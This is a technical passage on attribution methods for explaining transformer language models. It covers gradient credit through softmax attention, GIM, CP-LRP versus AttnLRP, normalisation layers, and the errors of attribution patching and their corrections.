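This rule needs an extra forward pass, and its scores depend on the reference, as they do for integrated gradients. If the gate was already closed in the reference, it would get no credit. The rule is also still defined for only two factors, so applying it to a longer product one multiplication at a time again gives a result that depends on how the factors are bracketed.

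## Softmax attention and normalisation layers

An attention head is a gated layer whose gates always add up to 1, so it can take more from one position only by taking less from the others. For a head that gathers information at one position, the computation is

aⱼ = q·kⱼ / √d, sⱼ = exp(aⱼ) / Σₖ exp(aₖ), o = Σⱼ sⱼ·vⱼ

Here q is the query vector of the gathering position, kⱼ and vⱼ are the key and value vectors of each position j it can read, and d is the length of the key vectors. The attention scores aⱼ measure how well the query matches each key. The softmax function turns them into attention weights sⱼ, and the output o is the weighted average of the values. The queries and keys therefore determine how much of each position's value the head moves.

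An explainer that works backward through an attention head can freeze the attention weights, so that all the credit goes to the values, or let some credit flow through the weights to the queries and keys. This choice affects how much credit early layers get, because much of an early layer's effect may come from changing where later heads attend. In "The Colosseum is in", an early layer might mark "Colosseum" as a landmark, and a later head might attend to the word because of the mark. If the mark doesn't change the value the head reads, an explainer that freezes the weights gives the early layer no credit for it.

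### Why redundant positions have no gradient

Even when credit can flow through the weights, very little may arrive. If each value is a single number, the slope of the output with respect to an attention score is

∂o/∂aⱼ = sⱼ · (vⱼ − o)

Raising the attention score aⱼ pulls the output toward vⱼ, unless position j has zero weight or vⱼ already equals the output. *GIM* (Edin, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0. The output is 1, which equals the first two values, and the third weight is zero, so the gradients with respect to all three scores are zero. Removing either of the first two scores also leaves the output unchanged, because the softmax moves its weight to the other position, which has the same value. Removing both makes the output fall to 0.

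Real attention weights are never exactly zero, but the result hardly changes. Attention scores of 5, 5 and 0 give weights of 0.498, 0.498 and 0.003, and an output of 0.997:

| Way of scoring | First position | Second position |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Shapley sharing | 0.498 | 0.498 |

The values at the two positions still receive about half a unit of credit each through the weighted average. The missing credit is for directing the head's attention to those positions, and it belongs to whatever computed the queries and keys.

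Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair, a special case of the compensation that a later section covers. They looked for it in Llama-3.2 1B by removing a head's two largest attention scores, first separately and then together. The joint effect was consistently larger than the sum of the separate effects. They examined only cases where several positions contributed to the output, so the result doesn't show what share of all attention is redundant.

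They also argue that redundant components deserve credit. In Judea Pearl's firing squad example, two soldiers shoot a prisoner and either shot alone would have killed him. Both soldiers are responsible, even though the prisoner would still have died if one had not fired. However, a component that starts contributing only after another fails deserves no credit for the original output. By this standard, leave-one-out is the wrong reference for redundant attention.

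### GIM's three changes to the backward pass

Edin and colleagues propose gradient interaction modifications (GIM), a method that modifies how gradients flow back through three kinds of operation but leaves the model's output unchanged.

| Change | What the backward pass does | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax temperature | Halves the attention scores, then computes the softmax gradient | Redundant attention |
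| Frozen normalisation | Treats the divisor in each normalisation layer as a constant | Rescaling that hides a component's effect |
| Division at products | Halves the gradient where a weight multiplies a value, a query multiplies a key, or a gate multiplies a signal | Double counting |

The division is the half rule from the previous section. Halving the attention scores makes the weights more even. In the example with attention scores of 5, 5 and 0, the third weight rises from 0.003 to 0.039. For either of the first two positions, sⱼ · (vⱼ − o) rises from 0.0017 to 0.019, which is eleven times as much but still far below the Shapley value. If the first two scores were 20 instead of 5, the gradient would stay close to zero with or without halving.

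The temperature also raises gradients where nothing is redundant. For two positions with attention scores of 5 and 0 and values of 1 and 0, it raises the slope from 0.007 to 0.070. A softmax over two positions is a sigmoid of the difference between their attention scores, so the original slope is small because the sigmoid is nearly flat there, which is also what hides the effect of a nearly closed gate. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that the temperature affects the backward pass in several ways, and that they cannot attribute the gain in faithfulness to redundancy alone.

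They tested GIM on components one layer at a time, replacing the layer's representations with their averages in order of credit and measuring comprehensiveness and sufficiency. In the early layers of Llama-3.2 1B, GIM clearly beat attribution patching, attribution patching with a corrected softmax gradient, and integrated gradients on both measures. Integrated gradients were slightly ahead in the middle and late layers. Other models and datasets showed similar patterns. If GIM corrects real errors, one would expect its advantage to appear in the early layers, because the credit of an early layer passes through more attention heads, products and normalisation layers than the credit of a late one.

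All the methods scored worse in the top layers. Edin and colleagues point out that the highest and lowest possible values of the two measures may change with depth, so the worse scores don't show that the methods are less accurate there.

To find out how much each change contributes, they scored input words with different combinations of the three. These are the comprehensiveness results on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions:

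| Changes applied | Llama-3.2 3B | Qwen-2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| None (gradient×input) | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Frozen normalisation | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Division at products | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Division and temperature | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| All three | 0.72 | 0.68 |

Freezing the normalisation alone has no effect for Llama, but it adds 0.23 when combined with the other two changes. This is probably because credit doubles at gates, and frozen normalisation passes the doubled credit on unless the explainer also divides credit at products.

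The temperature contributes less than the other two changes. Adding it to them raised comprehensiveness on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, from 0.60 to 0.62 in Llama-3.2 1B but lowered it from 0.62 to 0.51 in Qwen-2.5 1.5B. Over all datasets, the temperature helped most models but not this Qwen model, whose gradients were about a hundred times larger than the others'. Edin and colleagues could not establish whether the larger gradients were the cause. GIM's lead in early layers may therefore come mostly from the frozen normalisation and the division, although the layer-by-layer test doesn't separate the three changes.

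### CP-LRP and AttnLRP

LRP has a rule for each side of the choice. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, freeze the attention weights, which makes a head a linear layer with the weights as its coefficients. Each position then receives relevance in proportion to what it adds to the average:

R(vⱼ) = sⱼ·vⱼ / o · R(o)

Later papers call this method CP-LRP, for conservative propagation. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) notes that it amounts to signal-take-all, with the attention weight as the gate.

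Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, instead give half of the relevance to the values and half to the weights. The weights' half continues through the softmax by the rule

R(aⱼ) = aⱼ · (R(sⱼ) − sⱼ · Σₖ R(sₖ))

and then splits equally between the query and the key. Arras, Puri and colleagues prove that this softmax rule is the same as gradient×input.

The two rules differ in how much relevance they preserve. Under plain gradient×input, the credit of all the attention scores adds up to

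Σⱼ aⱼ · ∂o/∂aⱼ = Σⱼ sⱼ·aⱼ·(vⱼ − o)

Gradient×input gives the attention scores credit equal to the covariance between the scores and the values, using the attention weights as probabilities. The covariance is positive when the head attends most to the positions with the largest values. Each score is a product of a query and a key, and each of these receives the full covariance, so the total credit exceeds the head's output by twice the covariance. Ali and colleagues prove this for heads whose scores and inputs average to zero, and conclude that gradient×input can give some heads too much credit and others too little.

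An attention head with scores of 2 and 0 and values of 3 and 1 has softmax weights of 0.88 and 0.12, so its output is 2.76.

| Method | Credit to values | Credit to queries and keys | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×input | 2.76 | 0.84 | 3.60 |
| CP-LRP | 2.76 | 0 | 2.76 |
| AttnLRP | 1.38 | 0.21 | 1.59 |

AttnLRP assigns 1.38 units of relevance to the attention weights, but only 0.21 remain after it propagates them back through the softmax. Arras, Puri and colleagues defend this loss by comparing it to a bias. A softmax has a nonzero output even when all its inputs are zero, so part of the relevance belongs to the function itself. Such losses may help explain why AttnLRP's input scores accounted for only a fraction of the logit in the audio-visual models that Cascone and colleagues studied. *Revisiting LRP* reports that LRP methods for transformers also break conservation by overlooking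 the positional encoding, the part of the model that represents word order.

AttnLRP doesn't solve the redundancy problem either. In the example with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, it assigns relevance of 0.25 to each of the first two weights. The softmax rule turns both amounts into zero, so half of the head's relevance disappears and the queries and keys receive none.

### Freezing attention in some layers of BERT

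*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares CP-LRP and AttnLRP in BERT, a 12-layer language model, after training for sentiment classification. It correlates each rule's token scores with the change in the predicted class's logit when each token is masked in turn. On SST, a dataset of short movie-review excerpts, the correlation was 0.52 for CP-LRP and 0.22 for AttnLRP. On the longer reviews of IMDB, it was 0.26 and 0.25, respectively.

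They then froze the attention weights in some layers and used AttnLRP's rules in the rest. These are the correlations with leave-one-out:

| Layers with frozen attention | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| None (AttnLRP) | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 1–6 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 1–9 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| 7–12 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| 11–12 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| All (CP-LRP) | 0.52 | 0.26 |

You et al. conclude that freezing helps most in the middle and late layers, and that letting relevance through the softmax can help in earlier ones. The SST results support this, since freezing layers 7 to 12 gives the whole improvement and freezing the first six as well lowers the correlation slightly. On IMDB, however, freezing the last two layers makes agreement worse, and the best results come from freezing the first seven to nine. The middle layers are the only ones where freezing helps on both datasets.

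A single head suggests why freezing might match leave-one-out. When one masks position j, the other weights grow to fill the gap, and the output changes by

sⱼ · (vⱼ − mⱼ)

where mⱼ is the weighted average of the remaining values. CP-LRP's score is sⱼ·vⱼ, which is the same number if the other values average out to zero. AttnLRP halves this term and adds one that depends on aⱼ itself. But a softmax responds only to differences between attention scores, so how far a single one lies from zero indicates little about the effect of masking its position. The added term may be mostly noise in this test.

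### What insertion and deletion tests favour

AttnLRP does better in other tests. Achtibat and colleagues report that it was more faithful than existing methods on Llama 2, Mixtral 8x7b, Flan-T5 and vision transformers. Edin and colleagues tested AttnLRP and CP-LRP on five Llama and Qwen models. On FEVER, AttnLRP's comprehensiveness ranged from 0.60 to 0.75 and CP-LRP's from 0.21 to 0.68, with AttnLRP scoring higher on every model. However, these models have SwiGLU layers, and CP-LRP, as Edin and colleagues describe it, changes only the attention weights and the normalisation. The doubling at gates may therefore explain part of its lower scores.

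The advantage is less clear in BERT, which has no such gates. You et al. used the same metric as in the Mamba tests, the gap between two deletion curves, where higher is better.

| Ranking | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.78 | 3.14 |

They write that CP-LRP lags behind on these measures, but their results support this only on SST. Even there, CP-LRP trails by little compared with the effect of changing a single layer. Freezing layers 2 to 12 gives a gap of 0.98, and also freezing layer 1 reduces it to 0.79.

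In the last row, leave-one-out has a smaller gap than both LRP methods, and on IMDB less than half of theirs, so the two kinds of test measure different properties. If a review contains both "dreadful" and "awful", removing either word alone may change the output little, in which case leave-one-out ranks both low. A deletion curve also measures the effect of removing both. An explainer can therefore disagree with leave-one-out and still order the words well for cumulative removal. This doesn't establish that AttnLRP's advantage comes from handling redundancy, since its softmax rule misses the redundant attention in Edin and colleagues' example.

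Arras, Puri and colleagues avoided removal altogether. They asked models to choose between singular and plural verbs in about 29,000 sentences from Wikipedia, each with a misleading noun between the subject and the verb. A good explainer should rank the subject highly. The table shows how often it was among the two highest-scored tokens:

| Model | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 69% | 78% |
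| GPT-2 Small | 74% | 71% |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 69% | 88% |

The larger versions of the three models gave the same order. Arras, Puri and colleagues could not explain why GPT-2 differs. Neither rule is more faithful in general, even within one architecture. In BERT, AttnLRP is better at finding the subject, but CP-LRP is closer to leave-one-out on sentiment.

### How much of a patching effect runs through attention

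Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, directly measured how much of an effect is lost when attention patterns are frozen. They used six small language models and 78 tasks, each with pairs of prompts that call for different answers. They replaced the residual stream in one region of the sentence, at one layer, with its value from the other prompt and recorded the change in the answer's log odds. They then repeated the patch with all later attention patterns held at their original values. Across 18,221 combinations of region and layer, 90% of the summed effect remained.

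Changes in later heads' attention patterns thus account for only about a tenth of the total. This supports freezing the patterns as an approximation to activation patching, but patching measures only what differs between two prompts. In the paper's running example, the prompts differ in two words of a movie review, so the heads are unlikely to attend to different positions. If a head attends to "Colosseum" rather than to "The" for the same reason in both prompts, no patch between them can reveal that reason. Attention may also matter much more at some individual sites than it does in the sum.

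Attention mattered more when the researchers patched only part of a state. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a direction in the residual stream such that copying the state along that direction alone changes the answer. Freezing attention removed 39% of DAS's summed effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz explain this geometrically. Let Δ be the full difference between the two states, and let g be the gradient of a later attention score. To first order, a full patch changes that score by g·Δ, while copying only along a unit direction u changes it by (g·u)(u·Δ).

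Suppose g = (1, 0) and Δ = (0, 1). The full patch leaves the attention score unchanged, but patching only along the diagonal u = (0.71, 0.71) changes it by 0.71 · 0.71 = 0.5. A learned patch, such as a DAS patch, can therefore redirect attention even when the full patch would not. An explainer with frozen weights would miss much more of the effect of a DAS patch than of a full one, so how accurate it looks depends on the choice of intervention.

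### Why credit cancels at a normalisation layer

Normalisation layers keep the size of activations steady. LayerNorm subtracts the mean from the numbers in the residual stream and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm, a common alternative, skips the subtraction. Both then apply learned scales, which make no difference here. The essential step is division by a measure of size, such as the vector's length:

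y = x / ‖x‖

For x = (3, 4), the length is 5 and y is (0.6, 0.8). Doubling x to (6, 8) leaves y unchanged, so y has degree 0 and, by Euler's theorem, the gradient×input scores sum to zero. Take y₁ + y₂ = 1.4 as the output:

| Method | x₁ = 3 | x₂ = 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×input | 0.096 | −0.096 | 0 |
| Gradient×input, length held at 5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

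Treating the length as a constant makes the layer linear and restores the total credit. Leave-one-out gives smaller scores because the layer scales up the remaining inputs. For example, removing x₁ lowers y₁ from 0.6 to 0 but raises y₂ from 0.8 to 1.

Real layers add a small constant ε to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. Ali and colleagues show that the total below a LayerNorm is then

ε / (ε + variance)

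times the total above. With a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.00001, about a thousandth of one percent gets through. They call this a relevance collapse, and CP-LRP prevents it by freezing the standard deviation as well as the attention weights. AttnLRP also freezes it.

In most language models, each block normalises its own copy of the stream, while the skip connection bypasses the normalisation. Suppose the stream starts as (3, 0). A block normalises its copy to (1, 0), computes (0, 4) from it, and adds the result to the stream, which becomes (3, 4). A final normalisation gives (0.6, 0.8), and the output is the second number, 0.8.

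| Method | Block | Starting value |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient×input | 0.288 | −0.288 |
| Gradient×input, both normalisations frozen | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Gradient×input gives the starting value negative credit, even though the block added (0, 4) only in response to that value. A larger starting value would not change what the block adds, but it would make the final normalisation shrink the block's contribution.

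The same cancellation happens at every depth. If a model normalises each block's input and the final stream, the stream's gradient×input scores at a given depth, summed over all positions, equal the negative of the later blocks' combined scores. When the later blocks mostly support the answer, the early stream's total is negative, and more negative at earlier depths. Freezing the normalisation removes this bias against early layers. The blocks' own scores don't cancel in this way, although in the example the unfrozen gradient still gives the block too little credit.

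Patching is a different case, because it usually replaces one nonzero state with another. The next table compares the true change in y₁ with two estimates, starting from x = (3, 4):

| New value of x | True change in y₁ | Ordinary gradient | Frozen length |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 0.2 | 0.224 | 0.2 |
| (6, 8) | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| (3, 0) | 0.4 | 0.384 | 0 |
| (−3, −4) | −1.2 | 0 | −1.2 |

The frozen estimate is exact when the vector's length stays the same, and the ordinary gradient is exact when only the length changes. The ordinary gradient does reasonably well for a moderate change, such as the one in the first row, but fails badly in the last row, where the patch reverses the vector. Normalisation should therefore cause less trouble for attribution patching between similar prompts than for gradient×input, which measures the whole distance from zero.

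### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

Nanda described LayerNorm as a particularly thorny nonlinearity for attribution patching, so removing it should have improved the estimates. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* by removing the LayerNorms from GPT-2 models. They replaced the standard deviation in each layer with a fixed average, one layer at a time, and trained the model briefly after each step so it could adapt. The resulting models predicted text almost as well as the originals. In GPT-2 Small, the loss on held-out web text was 0.07 higher than in a model that had the same extra training but kept its LayerNorms.

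Baroni and colleagues then ran activation patching and attribution patching on the residual stream before each block, using 480 IOI prompts. Attribution patching works poorly there, as Nanda had found, and it worked no better without LayerNorm. For each layer, they summed the absolute errors over all token positions and compared the models with and without LayerNorm. The average improvement from removing LayerNorm was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082 across layers, so the errors were slightly larger without it, if they differed at all. Baroni and colleagues infer that other nonlinearities cause most of the error.

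Direct logit attribution gave a very different result on the same models. This method normally keeps the final LayerNorm's scale fixed, even though removing a component would change that scale. In the original GPT-2 Small, its estimates for attention heads were off by 49% of the average true direct effect. The error was 58% in the model with extra training and 0% in the model without LayerNorm, where the final step is linear.

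LayerNorm thus causes large errors when an explainer removes a component's whole contribution from the final stream, but apparently only small ones when it estimates the effect of a swap between similar prompts. The evidence for the second claim is narrower, since it comes from one small model, one task and patches to the whole stream. The extra training also changed the model in other ways. In GPT-2 Medium, for example, the stream at the first token no longer grew to several times its usual length. Attention and the feed-forward layers may have become harder to approximate, which would hide a benefit from removing LayerNorm.

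## Why one gradient misestimates the effect of changing a layer

Attribution patching takes the slope of the output at an activation's current value and assumes that the slope stays constant up to the new value. Any nonlinear operation between the patched component and the output can make that assumption wrong. Removing the LayerNorms from GPT-2 did not improve the estimates, so most of the error must come from other nonlinear operations.

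The function f(a) = a² shows the error in its simplest form. If a patch moves a from 1 to 3, the output rises from 1 to 9, a change of 8. The slope at 1 is 2, so attribution patching predicts 2 · 2 = 4. One way to repair the estimate is to keep another term of the Taylor expansion, which writes a change as a series of ever finer corrections:

f(a + δ) − f(a) = f′(a)·δ + ½·f″(a)·δ² + remainder

Here δ is the size of the move, which is 2. Attribution patching uses only the first term, which gives 4. The second derivative of a² is 2, so the second term adds ½ · 2 · 2² = 4 and brings the estimate to 8. The other fix is to average the slope along the path. The slope rises linearly from 2 to 6, so its average is 4, and 4 · 2 is also 8.

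The error also depends on the direction of the patch. From 3 back to 1, the true change is −8, but the slope at 3 is 6, so the estimate is −12, which is one and a half times the true size. From 1 to 3, the estimate is only half the true size. Averaging the sizes of the two estimates gives exactly 8, because the second-order errors cancel.

Between a = 1 and a = 3, a³ changes by 26. The slopes at the two ends give estimates of 6 and 54, which average to 30, or 4 too high. The slope at the midpoint gives 24, which is 2 too low. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that the same ratio between the errors holds when a whole state is patched. On mirrored sets of prompts, the error of the ordinary gradient is, to leading order, −2 times that of the midpoint gradient. At the point where the model reads out its answer, midpoint gradients came close to the measured effect.

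### Saturation and cancellation

Kramár and colleagues identified two situations in which attribution patching can miss an important component altogether. The first is saturation, where the starting value lies on a flat part of a curve. Suppose a head chooses between two positions, and the first position's attention score is higher by 6, giving it an attention weight of 0.998. If a patch to the first position's key lowers the difference to −2, the weight falls by 0.878. The slope at the starting point predicts a fall of only 0.020, for the same reason that a gradient underestimates the importance of a closed gate.

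Tanyel and Ayvaz note that a small attention weight α becomes large only once its score has changed by about ln(1/α), which is about 6 for a weight of 0.0025.

AtP*, Kramár and colleagues' improved method, computes the softmax exactly when it scores queries and keys. It recomputes the attention weights with the patched query or key and multiplies their change by the gradient with respect to those weights. In the example, the change of −0.878 is then exact, and AtP* treats only the rest of the network as linear. Doing this for every query and key takes less compute than two additional forward passes.

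The second situation is cancellation. Suppose a head adds 1 to the answer's logit directly, and a later layer responds by subtracting 0.9, for a total effect of 0.1. If the gradient overstates the later layer's response by 10%, the response becomes 0.99 and the estimated total effect becomes 0.01, a tenth of the true value. Such cancellation requires later layers, so it should affect early and middle components more than the last ones.

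The remedy in AtP*, GradDrop, runs one backward pass for each layer, blocks the gradient through that layer's output, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. In a 12-layer network, blocking the layer that cancels the head gives an estimate of 1, blocking the head's own layer gives 0, and each of the other ten passes gives 0.01. The formula divides the sum by 11, which gives 0.1. This matches the true effect only by coincidence, since 24 layers would give about 0.05, but the head no longer vanishes from the ranking.

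In Pythia-12B, most of the improvement for attention components came from the correction for queries and keys. GradDrop raised the ranks of a few neurons that attribution patching had ranked far too low. Two of the most striking of these neurons had direct effects 5.4 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, as we would expect if indirect effects cancelled most of the direct ones. A third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between routes through later layers. GradDrop helped less when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the prompt.

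Kramár and colleagues measured how quickly each method finds the components with the largest effects, and attribution patching did better than every alternative except its own improved versions. This is evidence only about how well the method ranks components. They did not test how close its estimates are to the true effect sizes, which comparing layers requires. They are less sure that the approximation is good for whole layers, and suggest ordinary patching for those.

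### Averaging the slope along the path

Integrated gradients can match the effect of an exact patch, but each component then needs its own path. With ten steps per path, the 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B require 10,240 backward passes per prompt.

EAP-IG, a method for scoring the connections between components, avoids this by moving all the activations together, so ten steps need only ten passes. As in the earlier comparison of integrated-gradients variants, the scores divide up the joint change and no longer equal the effects of separate patches. EAP-GP was later designed to reduce errors from saturation, and Zhang and Wang list it among the rules that improve the search for the components behind a task.

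McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, replaced the output of each of the six blocks in Pythia-70M, a very small language model, with its average and measured the change in the loss, the error that training minimises. Estimates from attribution patching, which uses a single gradient, had a correlation of 0.05 with the measured changes and were 10 to 100 times too small. Estimates from integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path, had a correlation of 0.98, but this is expected because a path average for one block must match the measurement apart from rounding. The attribution patching result is more informative, though it comes from only six blocks and eight short texts.

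McCann's explanation is that the gradient is small and mostly noise near the end of training. A simple argument supports this. Moving a block's output slightly toward its average amounts to slightly changing the weights and biases that produce it. Training stops when such changes no longer lower the average loss, so the average slope in this direction is close to zero for every block, even if removing the block would raise the loss a lot. The argument applies to the average loss on ordinary text, but not to the difference between two logits on a chosen task, which most patching experiments measure.

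### A correction from curvature

Zhang and Wang take the other route and add the second term of the Taylor expansion. An activation usually consists of many numbers, so the second derivative becomes a table of them, the Hessian H, with one entry for each pair of numbers. If M is the output and δ the change in the activation, the error of attribution patching is

E = ½·δᵀHδ + Φ(δ)

The first part measures how much the output curves in the direction of the patch. The remainder Φ depends on how quickly the curvature changes along that direction.

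Dividing the curvature term by the estimate gives what Zhang and Wang call the reliability score:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2·|∇M·δ|)

A score near 0 means curvature hardly matters, and a score of 1 means the correction is as large as the estimate. For a² moved from 1 to 3, the score is 4/4 = 1. For the saturated attention weight above, it is about 4. Adding the correction there changes the estimate from −0.020 to −0.098, which is only 11% of the true −0.878. The score is a useful warning here, even though the correction is far too small.

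The full Hessian of an activation with 1,000 numbers has a million entries, but the correction needs only its product with δ. To get this product, one computes the gradient, multiplies it by δ to obtain a single number, and takes the gradient of that number. When δ is too large for one correction, the multi-step version repeats the calculation along the path:

1. Divide δ into K equal steps s = δ/K and set the total to zero.
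2. At the current activation, compute the gradient g of the output.
3. Take the gradient of g·s, which gives v, the product of the Hessian and s.
4. Add g·s + ½·s·v to the total.
5. Move the activation by s and repeat from step 2 until K steps are complete.

With K = 1, this is the single correction. The upper limit on the remaining error is

L₃·‖δ‖³ / (6K²)

where L₃ is the fastest rate at which the Hessian changes along the path. Doubling the number of steps therefore cuts the limit to a quarter. The function a³, moved from 1 to 3, follows this rule exactly:

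| Method | Backward passes | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient | 1 | 6 | −20 |
| One correction | 2 | 18 | −8 |
| Two steps | 4 | 24 | −2 |
| Five steps | 10 | 25.68 | −0.32 |
| True change | – | 26 | 0 |

Ten gradients at evenly spaced midpoints also take ten passes and give 25.98, so the Hessian has no built-in advantage over a path average with the same number of passes. In Zhang and Wang's tests with ten passes each, the five-step correction was significantly more accurate than integrated gradients on two of nine tasks, and the two methods tied on the other seven.

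Zhang and Wang claim that the single correction scales well because it computes the product for all components at once, then extracts each component's part. On Pythia-410M, this took 2.8 times as long as plain attribution patching. They estimate that integrated gradients would take about 25 days on one graphics processor for a single task on Llama-3.1-8B. The single correction took between 2.4 and 28.7 hours per task on their larger models.

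However, the shortcut moves all the activations together, so each component's estimated effect also includes its interactions with the others. Suppose y = x₁ · x₂ and both factors move from 1 to 2. Patching x₁ alone changes y by 1, which the plain gradient estimates exactly. The joint correction would add half a unit for the interaction, giving 1.5.

Computing the correction for each component separately avoids this but can be slow. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* reports timings for feed-forward neurons in Gemma-2-9B on IOI. A five-step correction of 256 neurons took 169 seconds per layer, while patching all 14,336 neurons exactly took 125 seconds.

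### How large the errors are

Zhang and Wang tested attention heads on IOI, prompts that ask for facts, and a task that requires a later year to follow an earlier one. Their main measure is the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of all true effects.

| Model and task | One gradient | One correction | Five steps | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
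| GPT-2, IOI | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IOI | 14.80 | 5.69 | 2.94 | 3.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | – |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.65 | 65.58 | 64.41 | 63.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 | – |

On IOI, curvature explains most of the error in three of the four models. In Llama-3.1-8B, five steps remove 82% of it.

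In Pythia-410M, a single curvature correction more than doubled the error. Zhang and Wang attribute this to patches so large that the curvature at the starting point no longer describes the path. The function 1 − e⁻ᵃ, which levels off as a grows, shows how this happens. It rises by 0.98 when a moves from 0 to 4. The gradient at 0 predicts a rise of 4, and the correction subtracts 8, giving an estimate of −4, which is further off and has the wrong sign. Taking four equal steps and correcting each one gives 0.78.

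The results for facts need a different explanation. A path average should approach the true effect as the number of steps grows, yet in Gemma-2-2B its error is still 41%. The five-step correction uses a different calculation and has almost the same error, so both methods have probably converged. If so, curvature causes only about 11 of the 52 percentage points of error. Most of the rest would come from some other mismatch between the estimates and the exact patches, such as numerical precision or a difference in what each one replaces. The same reasoning applies to Pythia-410M on IOI, where both methods level off at 17% to 18%.

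The reliability score can be used to choose which components to correct. On IOI in GPT-2, correcting only those with a score of at least 0.1 gave 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation. But the score is only a rough guide. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the components above the threshold had errors that large.

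### Curvature at the component and downstream

For an activation that passes through a chain of operations, the curvature of the output is a sum with one term for each nonlinear operation:

(slope from the activation to the operation)² · (curvature of the operation) · (slope from the operation to the output)

A linear operation adds no term of its own. An operation far downstream can dominate the sum if the patch changes its input substantially and the operation is curved around that input.

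Zhang and Wang compared the curvature of the whole network with that of the patched neuron's own activation function. In three model families, the network's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two had a correlation of only 0.04. Correcting the estimates with the activation function's curvature alone produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction. From these figures, they conclude that most of the error arises downstream and that earlier repairs such as AtP* address the wrong quantity.

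The comparison is weaker than it appears from these figures. The local formula they tested, ½·f″(z)·δ², leaves out the slope of the output with respect to the activation. This slope differs in size and sign from neuron to neuron, so omitting it would spoil the correlation even if the activation function caused all the curvature.

Their results for different kinds of component allow a more direct test. These are median relative errors in Pythia-410M:

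| What the patch replaces | One gradient | One correction |
|---|---|---|
| Output of an attention head | 4.1% | 1.1% |
| Neuron, after its activation function | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Neuron, before its activation function | 35.2% | 11.7% |
| Whole residual stream | 45.4% | 13.6% |

Replacing a neuron's value before its activation function has the same effect on the rest of the network as replacing it after. Starting the estimate before the activation function adds only that one operation, yet the gradient's error is eight times as large. For these neurons, most of the error therefore comes from the first operation, however many layers follow. Kramár and colleagues scored neurons after the activation function for this reason.

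The case for downstream curvature is stronger for attention heads, because a head's output enters the residual stream through a linear map, so any error in estimating the effect of changing it must arise in later operations. The error for the whole residual stream is about eleven times the error for a head, which fits the earlier finding in GPT-2 Small that the effects of large swaps are the hardest to estimate.

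### A head ranked 27th instead of 7th

A gradient estimate whose error is usually small can still miss an important component. One of the heads that matter for IOI in GPT-2 Small is L4H11 (layer 4, head 11, both counted from zero), which detects repeated words, such as the name that appears twice in an IOI prompt.

| Score | Effect of L4H11 | Rank among 144 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 0.765 | 7 |
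| Attribution patching | 0.174 | 27 |
| With one correction | 0.404 | 12 |

A researcher who examined only the 20 heads with the highest estimates would have missed this head. Its reliability score of 1.32 is well above the threshold of 0.3, so the warning would have flagged it. The correction recovers only about half of the true effect, but that is enough to put the head back among the top 20. Zhang and Wang say that attribution patching tends to underrate heads whose activation vectors have large magnitudes, because swapping names then causes a large change.

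The correction barely changes the ranking over all heads. On the same task, the rank correlation with activation patching was 0.568 before the correction and 0.567 after. The correction mainly improves the estimated sizes of the largest effects and the choice of heads near the selection cutoff.

### Learning the errors from a few exact patches

In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Wang et al. replace the curvature calculation with measurement. Their method, Guided-AP, uses the fact that many errors on the same prompt have the same sign. In 43% to 51% of cases in Gemma-2-9B, depending on the task, at least three quarters of the errors in a layer had the same sign.

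For each layer, Guided-AP patches 64 neurons that represent the full range of estimates, takes the median error, and adds that median to the estimate for every neuron it does not patch. It then patches up to 192 of the neurons with the largest estimates. This lowered the average error by 17% to 26% on three tasks, compared with spending the same time patching only the neurons with the largest estimates. In Qwen3-32B, the reduction was 14% to 18%.

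When the researchers instead took the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates, which are unusual and have unusual errors, the shift increased the error in eight of nine settings.

Adding the same amount to every unmeasured neuron's estimate does not change their order within the layer, but it can greatly change how the layer compares with others. If all 14,336 estimates in a layer are too low by 0.0001, the neurons are still ranked correctly, but the layer's total is too low by about 1.4. Such a small error per neuron can therefore change which of two layers appears more important.

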